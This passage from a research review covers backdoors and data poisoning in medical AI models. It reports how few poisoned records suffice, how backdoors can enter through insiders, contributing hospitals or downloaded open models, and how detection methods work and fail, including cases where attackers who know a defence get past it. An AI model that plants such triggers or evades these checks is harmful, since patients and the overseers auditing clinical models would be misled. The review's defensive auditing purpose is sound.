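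*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) found the same problem when misinformation entered a model's original training text. According to a summary by Goh, Liu and colleagues in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful medical text more likely, but poisoned models still did about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks. Goh, Liu and colleagues hope that tests of multi-step clinical reasoning will expose more tampering. Such tests might detect false information that affects many answers, but they would miss a backdoor unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

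Medical image models have the same weakness. Khan and colleagues report that an earlier attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on several of these models while preserving accuracy on clean images. The attacker altered only a small set of added parameters that adapts the main model to a task, and left the main model itself unchanged.

### How many poisoned records does it take?

Researchers used to state how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not.

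For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. At 0.1%, a share assumed in earlier research, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The same pattern appeared in later training, when an existing model was trained to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success of a given number of poisoned ones.

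These results concern simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Changing a model's general advice may take far more data than adding a narrow rule. Yang and colleagues needed many poisoned examples, and the harm increased with their share of the training set.

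It is less clear how the finding applies to hospital records. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 samples can compromise medical AI regardless of dataset size, but much of their evidence comes from laboratory tests on everyday photographs and general text. Joe and colleagues varied the percentage of poisoned records within a single dataset, so their results cannot separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the number of poisoned records. In a training set the size of *BadCLM*'s, 0.4% would be about 56 visits. It is unknown whether 56 poisoned records would be enough to plant a backdoor among the two million patients at SickKids.

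### Routes into private training

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data, its weights or the design of its network, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on backdoors. Keeping the data private mainly restricts the first route, because few people can add or change records in a hospital's database, whereas anyone can publish a web page that a language model may later learn from.

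Those few still include many ordinary employees. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who can add or change records as part of their jobs. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly says that AI companies know attackers may poison public text but may underestimate the risk from insiders later in training.

Poisoned records can also come from a hospital that contributes data to a shared model. If 50 hospitals supply 20,000 records each, 250 poisoned records from one of them are 1.25% of that hospital's contribution but only 0.025% of the total. The organisers may have no right to examine any hospital's records.

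The third route is through the model rather than the private data. Few hospitals can afford to train a large language model from scratch, and Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules often lead them to run an open model on their own computers. If that model already contains a backdoor, further training on clean records may not remove it. Goh and colleagues cite experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived all three main methods of safety training. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* adds that public model repositories still lack strong records of origin and automatic checks for backdoors. Khan and colleagues describe a variant in which a hospital sends clean, labelled data to an outside company and gets back an adapted model with a backdoor.

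Private training data also make a backdoor harder to investigate afterwards, because only the data holder can search them for suspicious records. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law discourages even the holder's staff from comparing records across patients, though they regard this as a practical obstacle that a formal security procedure could overcome.

Access to the training data would help an auditor, who could still miss a backdoor after inspecting it. *AI Integrity* describes an attack in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the training data, because the model learned both by generalising from other examples.

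### Has this happened in a hospital?

No backdoor has been publicly documented in a clinical model in use. The clinical examples above are all experiments, and Abtahi and colleagues state that their own eight attack scenarios are "not documented incidents". Their estimate that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack is also a judgement rather than a measurement. *AI Integrity* reports a real case outside medicine, in which a person known as Pliny the Liberator put a backdoor into DeepSeek R1, a language model from China, by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

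The lack of known clinical cases is only weak evidence that none exist, since the tests hospitals normally run would not find a backdoor. But there are reasons to expect few cases. An attacker has to influence the training and later get the trigger into a patient's record. A hospital employee who can add the trigger could often cause the same harm more simply by falsifying a test result. A backdoor is more useful to someone who can influence what a record contains but not the decision itself, such as a supplier or a patient who wants to be seen sooner.

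*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that in November 2025, a coalition of more than 400 health organisations named model poisoning as one of the threats that AI-enabled medical devices need dedicated defences against.

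## How much clean data does backdoor detection need, and can surrogate data replace it?

An auditor can look for a backdoor in the training records or in the finished model. Searching the records requires the whole training set, which only the data holder has. Searching the model requires its weights and, for most methods, a clean reference set of records that the auditor trusts to be free of triggers. An outside auditor's chances of finding a backdoor therefore depend on how many clean records the search requires and how closely they must resemble the private data.

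### Searching the training records

Before a neural network gives its answer, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. A network with a backdoor reacts to the trigger in a poisoned record and to the signs of disease in an ordinary one, so the two tend to produce different activations even when they have the same label. Two methods from 2018 use this difference.

The spectral signature method gives every record a score. For all the records with one label, the software finds the average activations ā and the direction v in which the activations vary most. A record with activations a then gets

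score = ((a − ā) · v)²

Suppose the clean records lie at 0 along this direction and the poisoned ones at 10. If a tenth of the records are poisoned, the average is 1, so each clean record scores 1 and each poisoned record scores 81. The data holder can inspect or remove the records with the highest scores.

Activation clustering splits the records with each label into two groups with similar activations. It does this even when the data is clean, so it needs a rule for deciding when a group is suspicious. One such rule flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of that label's records.

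*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tests both methods on 4,708 small chest X-rays. The simulated attacker put a white square in the corner of some pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Poisoned share of the training images | Attack success rate | AUROC of spectral signatures | Poisoned images found by clustering |
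|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% |

Clustering found nearly all the poisoned images and raised no false alarms on unpoisoned data. Spectral signatures scored lower as the poisoning increased, mostly because of how the test combined the two labels. It ranked each image only against others with the same label, so the highest-ranked pneumonia images counted as suspicious although none was poisoned. Even if every poisoned image had outranked every clean image labelled normal, the AUROCs would have been only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900.

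Both methods failed on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. The attack worked 97% of the time, but clustering found nothing and the spectral AUROC was 0.545. Clustering failed because the poisoned photographs made up half of the attacker's chosen class, so neither group was small enough to trigger the 35% rule. The study doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the formula suggests that an even split gives poisoned and clean records similar scores. For example, if half the records are at 0 and half are at 10, the average is 5 and every record scores 25.

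A hospital is more likely to face the opposite problem, too few poisoned records to stand out. The test did not include poisoning rates below 1%, and some of the attacks described earlier needed far less. Among a million patients with the same label, the direction of greatest variation probably reflects something like age, and 250 poisoned records would hardly affect it.

An outsider could send the software to the hospital and ask for the results, as in federated evaluation. But if the model is an open one that the hospital downloaded and adapted, even the hospital cannot run either method on the original training data, because it never had those data.

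### Trigger inversion

Without the training data, an auditor can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. A tiny change to one picture is often enough to make an image classifier mislabel it. A single change that makes the classifier give nearly every picture the same wrong label normally has to be much larger. In a backdoored model, a small change is enough because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it this way.

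Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, turned this into a test. For each pair of classes s and t, they look for the change v that

minimises the size of v

subject to f(x + v) = t for at least 80% of the clean images x from class s.

Here f is the model. The search has four steps:

1. Start with no change at all.
2. Use the model's weights to calculate which small adjustment to every pixel would most increase the average probability of class t, and add it to v.
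3. Repeat until the model assigns 80% of the class s images to class t, then record the size of v.
4. Do the same for every other pair of classes, and check whether any of the recorded sizes is abnormally small.

Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs. A backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine of them, so Xiang and colleagues set aside the nine smallest changes and use the other 81 to estimate what is normal for this model. They report a backdoor if a model without one would have less than a 5% chance of producing a change as small as the smallest one.

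Neural Cleanse, a slightly older method, runs one search per class, looking for the smallest patch that sends images from all the other classes to it. Suppose a model sorts skin photographs into ten diagnoses. For nine of them, the patches cover 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55 pixels. For "harmless mole", nine pixels are enough. The median of the ten sizes is 49.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. The anomaly index is

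index = 0.6745 × (distance from the median) / (median distance)

For "harmless mole" this gives 0.6745 × 40.5 / 2.5, or 10.9, far above the usual alarm threshold of 2. The diagnosis that needed 55 pixels has an index of only 1.5. The auditor now has a suspected target class and a nine-pixel patch to examine.

This outlier test cannot work on models that give only a yes or a no, as many clinical models do. With two patch sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both always have an index of 0.67. The test by Xiang and colleagues would have only one number from which to estimate what is normal. An auditor of a readmission model would need another standard of comparison, such as the changes required by several similar models known to be sound.

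### How many clean images are enough?

Xiang and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They put backdoors in 75 of them, using about 1,000 poisoned images alongside 50,000 clean ones. They then searched each classifier for a backdoor using 100 clean images per class.

| Classifiers (25 of each) | Flagged by Xiang and colleagues' basic method | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, affecting one class | 92% | 36% |
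| Faint pattern over the whole image, affecting one class | 92% | 16% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, affecting all other classes | 100% | 100% |
| No backdoor | 0% | 16% |

Neural Cleanse did badly when the trigger worked only on inputs from one class, because it assumes that a trigger works on inputs from every class. In a hospital, an attacker might care only about patients with one disease, so the reference set may need enough patients of each kind to search for a trigger in each group separately.

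The researchers then repeated the search on the four-pixel backdoors with fewer images. Ten per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the backdoors, and the rate levelled off above 25 per class, which is about 250 images in all, or half a percent of the number used for training. The 80% figure comes from 25 classifiers, so its margin of error is about 15 points, and the test used only one kind of trigger. The images may not need labels, since an auditor can group them by the model's predictions if the model is reasonably accurate.

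A better search can recover a backdoor's trigger from less clean data. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) starts from a single clean image. The method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages the model's outputs. This suppresses the model's responses to meaningless details but preserves its response to the trigger. On four backdoored classifiers, the recovered triggers worked on 88% to nearly 100% of images. Given the same image, Neural Cleanse recovered triggers that worked on at most 16% of images.

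Sun and Kolter need only the single clean image to search for a trigger, but they need others to identify the attacker's class, because they check whether the recovered trigger also works on those images. This check could suit two-class models because it doesn't look for an outlier among many classes, and one of the four classifiers had only two. But all four triggers were small patches, and Sun and Kolter leave using their method as a detector to future work.

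### A newer method that still needs clean samples

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, don't search for a trigger to find the attacker's class. They freeze the model's weights W and train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, to recognise one class from clean samples. If the model already has a shortcut to that class, the adapter should need only a small change ΔW, pointing in much the same direction as the existing weights. They therefore score each class by

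score = (alignment of ΔW with W) − (size of ΔW relative to W)

after putting both quantities on a common scale, and name the class with the highest score.

When 20% of the training data was poisoned, which is a very heavy attack, the method identified the right class for 86.7% of the models, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the method listed about three suspect classes per model, and the list included the right one for 42% of the models. Picking three of the ten classes at random would succeed 30% of the time, and with only 24 models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

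The method assumes a clean reference set of the same kind as the training data, but not drawn from it. For a private hospital model, that means records of other patients from the same hospital or a very similar one. An outsider may find these records almost as hard to get as the training data.

### Images from outside the task

Surrogate data could work better for backdoor detection than for accuracy tests, because it may not have to resemble the hospital's patient data. To find a trigger, the auditor needs only inputs on which the trigger works, and many triggers work on almost any input. Surrogate data also has an advantage if someone has tampered with the hospital's database, because the hospital's own "clean" records may then contain the trigger.

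*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary photographs. It examined versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, that a simulated outside company had adapted to a customer's task. The auditor had the model's weights and 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to the classes being examined. For each class, the software searched for one faint change to the photographs that would make the model assign them all to that class. It then scored the class on how often the change worked and how easily the search had found it.

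The method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with one false alarm and two missed backdoors. The three errors involved aircraft types, textures and satellite images, and Jindal and colleagues attribute them to the model's difficulty in distinguishing the classes. This difficulty would be a concern for medical images if two diagnoses look alike.

They also varied the number of photographs. The figures below are the share of other photographs on which the recovered trigger worked, which is not the same as the share of backdoors detected:

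| Photographs used | Average over ten tasks | Human actions (UCF101) | Textures (DTD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 1% | 11% |
| 500 | 89% | 53% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 84% | 80% |

Jindal and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 photographs, but fewer may be enough. Their software goes through the photographs once, 32 at a time, so it makes 32 rounds of adjustment with 1,000 photographs, 16 with 500 and only four with 100. When they used all 1,000 but took them 64 at a time, which also gives 16 rounds, the average was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 photographs. Much of the drop with fewer photographs may therefore come from stopping the search too early, and an auditor with 100 photographs could try going through them repeatedly.

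Images from the task itself worked slightly better on average, at 98.6% compared with 95.3% for the outside photographs. Most of the gap came from a few tasks, such as human actions, where using task images raised the figure from 84% to 99%.

These results depend on the backdoor working even on unrelated images. If an attacker trained the trigger to work only on X-rays showing a fracture, photographs of dogs would probably not reveal it. Public X-rays might, but Jindal and colleagues did not test medical images.

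### Samples reconstructed from the model

An auditor with no suitable images could try to extract some from the model, a technique called model inversion. In the simplest version, the auditor starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. The result usually still looks like noise, so newer methods search among the images that a separate generator can produce, which keeps the results realistic.

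*Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) found that realistic reconstructed images can still be poor substitutes for real ones. Some of the reconstructed traffic signs looked almost perfect, yet repairs based on them left the backdoor more than ten times as effective as repairs based on real images did. Tiny meaningless changes to the reconstructed signs could alter the model's answers, so the search for the backdoor's trigger found those changes instead. Chen and colleagues therefore also required that the model's answer stay the same when a reconstructed image changes slightly, and that the image fit the model about as well as its training images do.

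They tested removal of backdoors rather than detection, but removal begins with the same search for a trigger. These are averages over eight kinds of attack on a model that reads traffic signs, calculated from their published results:

| Images used for the repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real images per class | 4.5% | 97% |
| 20 reconstructed per class, with the added conditions | 7% | 93% |
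| 20 reconstructed per class, by an earlier method | 22% | 88% |
| Real signs from a different collection | 32% | 63% |

Before the repairs, every attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The reconstructed images worked almost as well for repair as real ones, and much better than images of signs from a different collection. But the auditor still needs surrogate data to train the generator, and Chen and colleagues used that same collection. A generator trained only on clean images should not reproduce the trigger, and the researchers found no trigger in their reconstructions.

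With patient records, a good reconstruction could breach privacy. Chen and colleagues note that researchers usually treat model inversion as a privacy threat, since it aims to recover something like the training data. The risk depends on what a class contains. In one of their models, which recognises faces, each class is a person, so a good reconstruction is a picture of that person. A class such as "readmitted within 30 days" covers thousands of patients, and a typical example need not resemble any of them. For a rare disease class with three patients, the risk is closer to that of the face model.

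Before sharing the weights, the hospital could measure the risk by checking whether the reconstructed records are closer to training patients' records than to held-out patients' records, as in a memorisation test.

Reconstructed samples can also be used to cross-check a result from clean samples. Arazzi and Nocera ran their test once with clean samples and once with samples reconstructed from the model. At 20% poisoning, both runs flagged the same class for 70% of the models, and that class was correct 98% of the time. At 1% poisoning, the class they agreed on was correct only 45% of the time.

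### Does this carry over to patient records?

Nearly all this evidence comes from images, where a small change is easy to define. In a patient's record, adding 5 to the systolic blood pressure makes little difference, while adding 5 to the potassium level makes it life-threatening. An auditor can put measurements on a common scale by dividing each by its usual spread, but a diagnosis code, such as the one for diabetes, is either present or absent, so the software cannot move towards the trigger in small steps.

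Xiang and colleagues suggest a way around this for text and other inputs that come in separate units. The auditor searches for a small change in the model's activations, which are ordinary numbers whatever the input. On their image classifiers, this worked about as well as searching the pixels, detecting 88% to 100% of the backdoors without a false alarm. They left other kinds of data to future work. A doctor also could not tell from a suspicious change in the activations which entries in the record form the trigger.

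Missing values also make triggers harder to find. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) used hospital data with about 57% of the values missing, and planted a trigger defined by which measurements are absent. A search that only adjusts recorded numbers will never find such a trigger. The search would also have to delete and fill in entries, which makes it much larger.

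Even a successful search is harder to interpret for medical records than for images. A few altered pixels should not change a diagnosis, so a tiny patch that does so is suspicious in itself. But in a sound model, adding a code for advanced cancer should sharply raise almost anyone's predicted risk of death. A small change to a medical record that has a large effect on the prediction is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until a doctor has judged whether the effect makes sense. It would be much harder to explain why adding two unrelated laboratory codes made the model rate almost every patient as low-risk.

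If the auditor can guess the general form of the trigger, they may be able to try every possibility. For a model that uses 1,000 codes, there are 499,500 pairs. Adding each pair to the records of 100 patients takes about 50 million predictions, or 14 hours at 1,000 predictions per second. The auditor could do this without the weights, and could use patients from MIMIC if the model accepts their records. Trying every set of three codes would take more than six months at the same speed.

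The few tests on tabular data are discouraging. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) adapted three defences to tables about forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy. Spectral signatures worked best, but an attacker who knew about the defence could usually get past it. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) used tables that mixed numbers with categories, as patient records do. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors, and spectral signatures missed most of them. Both teams set out to present attacks, so they had less reason to get the best out of the defences.

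Nobody appears to have published a test of trigger inversion on patient records, whether the hospital's own, surrogate or reconstructed. A hospital could run one without releasing any records. It would train several copies of its model, plant known backdoors in some of them, and let auditors examine all the copies inside its own computer system using only MIMIC records. The share of backdoors they found and the number of clean copies they wrongly flagged would show whether public records are good enough for trigger inversion.

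## Can a backdoor be found from the model alone?

If an auditor could find a backdoor using only the model, nobody would have to release patient records for the search. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls detection "data-free" only if the auditor has none of the model's training or test data and no surrogate data that resemble them. For a hospital's model, that rules out the hospital's own patient records and similar datasets such as MIMIC.

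### Looking for a class that is too easy to reach

The early data-free methods look for a class that the model predicts too readily. DF-TND, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, starts from images of random noise. It uses the model's weights to find small changes that push the noise towards each class, then measures how strongly the model responds. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's class, so the response for that class should be unusually strong.

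A method from 2021 doesn't run the model at all. It examines the last layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give every class a score. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the American TrojAI programme, explain why this can work. A model with a backdoor must choose the attacker's class whenever the trigger appears, whatever else the input contains, so that class tends to collect large positive weights. The auditor adds up the weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q test:

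Q = (gap between the largest sum and the next largest) / (gap between the largest and smallest sums)

Suppose a model has ten classes. Nine of the sums range from 4.1 to 5.0, and the tenth is 9.0. The gap between the tenth sum and the next highest is 4.0, and the full range is 4.9, so Q is 4.0/4.9, or 0.82. This is well above the usual limit of about 0.47 for ten values, so the auditor suspects the tenth class. The test can't work on a model with only two classes, because the gap always equals the range and Q is always 1.

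FreeEagle (2023) tests only the network's later layers. For each class, it searches for made-up activations that cause those layers to predict that class, then checks whether any class behaves abnormally.

### Random numbers in the last layers

Yu and colleagues' method, HTell, replaces the search with random numbers. It feeds them straight into the last layers, as if the earlier layers had produced them, and records the probability that the model gives each class. For N sets of random numbers, the average for class i is

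average confidence = (1/N) Σ p(n, i)

where p(n, i) is the probability of class i for the nth set. In a sound model with ten classes, each average might lie between 0.05 and 0.20. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of activations that lead to the attacker's class, so the average for that class might be 0.60. HTell raises an alarm if the highest average passes a threshold, and it names that class as the suspect. For one network design, it uses a related measure that gives more weight to very confident answers.

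Yu and colleagues compared HTell with earlier methods on 1,350 image classifiers with backdoors and 232 without:

| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND (2020) | 7% | 9% | 2.5 hours |
| Final-layer weights (2021) | 58% | 16% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| FreeEagle (2023) | 35% | 13% | 9 minutes |
| HTell (2026) | 99% | 2% | 12 milliseconds |

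DF-TND was no better than guessing. How well the final-layer test worked depended on the network's design. In a separate experiment with patch triggers, it found every backdoor in one design and none in another. Even with clean images, Neural Cleanse found only 47% of the backdoors, because many of the triggers were not small patches.

In a larger test, HTell missed 47 of 4,850 backdoors and raised nine false alarms on 426 clean models. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the training images. In a smaller test that varied the poisoning rate, HTell found all 48 backdoors at 10% and 43 of 48 at 1%. The test did not include rates below 1%, though some attacks need far less.

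Even a false-alarm rate of 2% is a problem if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one HTell alarm in 22 would be correct, so an alarm is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that it has a backdoor.

HTell also depends on data indirectly. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean models and 485 with backdoors to choose the thresholds and the range of the random numbers. The method is "data-free" in that the auditor needs no data from the suspect model's owner, but somebody still needs data to train the models used to set the thresholds. For a standard image network, public photographs may be enough. For an unusual network trained on patient records, the auditor would probably have to train similar networks on MIMIC and plant backdoors in some of them.

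A model that predicts readmission has only two classes, and most patients don't return, so it might classify most random numbers as "low risk" even without a backdoor. The image models had at least ten classes, so the results don't show whether HTell could distinguish this ordinary bias toward one class from a backdoor.

### Learning from known clean and backdoored models

Weight analysis compares the suspect model with models known to be clean and models known to have backdoors. The auditor summarises each layer's weights with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread, and trains a classifier on the known models to predict from these statistics whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor then applies the classifier to the suspect model's statistics. Once the classifier is trained, the check is quick because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

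Comparing individual weights is harder, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order, so the 5,000th weight in one need not correspond to the 5,000th in the other. One TrojAI team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. On networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones from 0.54 to 0.87. When all the models start from the same public model, their units stay in much the same order, and sorting can make detection worse. It lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one such set of networks.

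Large networks are harder to check. They have more weights than their task requires, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. The classifier also has to process more numbers for each network, so it needs more reference models to learn from, and large models cost the most to train.

### The TrojAI tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to test how well such methods work on models their inventors have never seen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks included recognising images, answering questions, playing simple games and detecting malicious software. No test set consisted of models trained on patient records.

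Research teams developed their detectors on some of the models, while NIST kept the others hidden. Each team sent its detector to NIST in a container, and NIST ran it on the hidden models in a virtual machine without network access and returned the scores. The teams therefore couldn't examine the hidden models by hand, but they could submit again about every 12 hours and gradually tune a detector to those models. NIST kept a further set of models to measure how much this tuning had inflated the scores.

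A hospital could use the same arrangement to protect its weights. Auditors would send their detectors, and the hospital would run them on its own computers and return the results, much as in federated evaluation.

Reese and colleagues report these AUROCs for two kinds of weight analysis:

| Task | Summary figures for each layer | Individual weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
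| Simple game | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The game with random layouts | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Weight analysis was excellent on some tasks and close to guessing on another. Results also varied within malware detection, where the summary figures gave AUROCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 on three sets of models. A good score on image models is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor detector would work on a hospital's readmission model.

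Trigger inversion, the search for an input change that forces one answer, was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. PICCOLO, one such method, reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language models. It inserts an adjustable mixture of all the words in the vocabulary into sample sentences, adjusts the mixture until the model makes mistakes, then checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of the likely trigger words. Inversion also gives the auditor a candidate trigger to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But it can be slow, and several existing methods took an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection model when the competition allowed ten minutes. A faster method cut this to a few hundred seconds.

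The teams' best results on large language models depended on the strength of the backdoors. In one of these tests, every backdoored model had an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger, and four teams' detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. When evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Both sets of models were small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the detectors' AUROC by a median of less than 0.05.

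A weak backdoor could still be useful to an attacker. If the trigger appeared in thousands of records, a supplier who wanted a hospital's model to favour its product would not need the trigger to work every time.

### Buying a test model from the supplier

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose testing the company that trains models. A consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer, supplies a dataset and asks the company to train a model on it. Since the authority knows the data and the training instructions, it can make its own reference models:

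1. It trains 14 clean models on computers it trusts, and 14 more with backdoors of its own.
2. It runs these models and the purchased one on the same test images, and measures how much their outputs differ.
3. It calculates the purchased model's median distance from the clean models.
4. It flags the model if this distance exceeds the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

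The authority can't simply check whether the purchased model is identical to a clean one, because randomness in training gives even honest runs different weights. The 14 clean models show how much variation to expect.

The method targets semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a kind of natural image rather than an added pattern. For example, a model that recognises vehicles and animals might label every picture of a flower as a ship. Methods that search for a small added pattern do badly here because there is none to recover. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, DF-TND classified every model as clean.

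Berta and colleagues tested each of their 28 reference models against the rest. On two image tasks, the method classified 26 of the 28 correctly. It classified all 28 correctly when the training instructions included mild adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small misleading changes to its inputs. The researchers chose the distance measure partly based on these results, so the results may overstate the method's accuracy, but it also made at most two errors per 28 models on three other network designs.

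The method did clearly worse with random noise instead of test images, classifying only 25 of the 28 ordinary models correctly on one task and 21 on the other.

The authority can do all this with public data, but the result applies only to the model it bought. A company that recognised the authority's order could deliver a clean model and tamper with the next customer's. A hospital that pays a company to train on its records could instead test the model it receives, because it has the data and can specify the training. The test would need 28 more training runs and would miss a backdoor that came from the hospital's own records, since the "clean" reference models would learn it too.

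### Reading the trigger from fine-tuning changes

When a hospital fine-tunes (further trains) a public language model on its own text, an auditor can compare the result with other versions of that model. Khilar (2026) uses this comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* to recover part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model.

The method needs the original public model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. One of the six serves as the reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

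σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's in one part of the network, and x(k) is the set of activations that the token produces there in the public model. A large σ(k) means that the two versions treat this token very differently. But some tokens have high values in every comparison, even between two clean models. The method therefore compares the other clean versions with one another to find the normal average μ(k) and spread s(k) for each token, then calculates

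z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

It repeats this for several early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then reports the top token that is a word or a substantial piece of one. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word and see whether the model misbehaves.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors Khilar tested on two model families. But the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. If the public model already had a backdoor when the hospital downloaded it, the reference would contain the backdoor too, and the subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

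The highest z can also serve as an alarm, but differences in training can cause false alarms. Khilar set the threshold using clean models trained in one way, then tested it on six other clean models. Two raised false alarms, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Their weights had changed less than usual, so subtracting the reference probably left mostly the reference's own changes, which looked abnormal. Khilar then rescaled every model's changes to the typical size before comparing them. None of the six raised an alarm, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. With only six clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

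Private training makes this problem more likely because an outsider may not know the hospital's learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the number of records. The auditor's reference models may therefore differ from the hospital's for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Rescaling corrects for the size of the changes but not necessarily for other differences. Reese and colleagues likewise found TrojAI's detectors extremely sensitive to learning rates and the length of training. A hospital could help without releasing any records by publishing its training settings, as the SickKids team largely did. The auditor could then train reference models with the same settings on other data. Khilar's results suggest that the reference models don't need to be trained on the same task, but nobody has shown this for medical records.

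### When an alarm does not mean a backdoor

A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer for one kind of input may have a backdoor or may just be poorly trained. Reese and colleagues describe this as a major source of false alarms throughout TrojAI, so NIST tried to include only accurate models. It set aside 28,235 others, either because they missed its accuracy standard or because it had made more than it needed. The published detection scores therefore come from accurate models. Many clinical outcomes are hard to predict, and a model with an AUROC of 0.70 may have more in common with the models that missed NIST's standard.

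An accurate model can also contain a natural backdoor, a shortcut it learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass. If a model relies on the rulers beside suspected melanomas, adding a ruler to a photograph of a harmless mole might change the diagnosis, just as a planted trigger would. An attacker who discovered the shortcut could exploit it. The hospital needs to fix the model either way, but only a planted trigger is a reason to investigate the supplier or staff.

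When Berta and colleagues gave their clean models images unrelated to the task, the models assigned far more of them to some classes than to others. Methods such as HTell look for a similar imbalance to detect backdoors, so their threshold must be high enough to allow for the imbalance found in clean models.

Clean records can help distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Ex-Ray, a method from a TrojAI team, swaps activations between ordinary images of two classes to find the units in the network that separate them. If a suspected trigger works through mostly the same units, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%. But it needs clean images from both classes, so an auditor who found a suspected trigger without data would still need data to tell whether it was planted.

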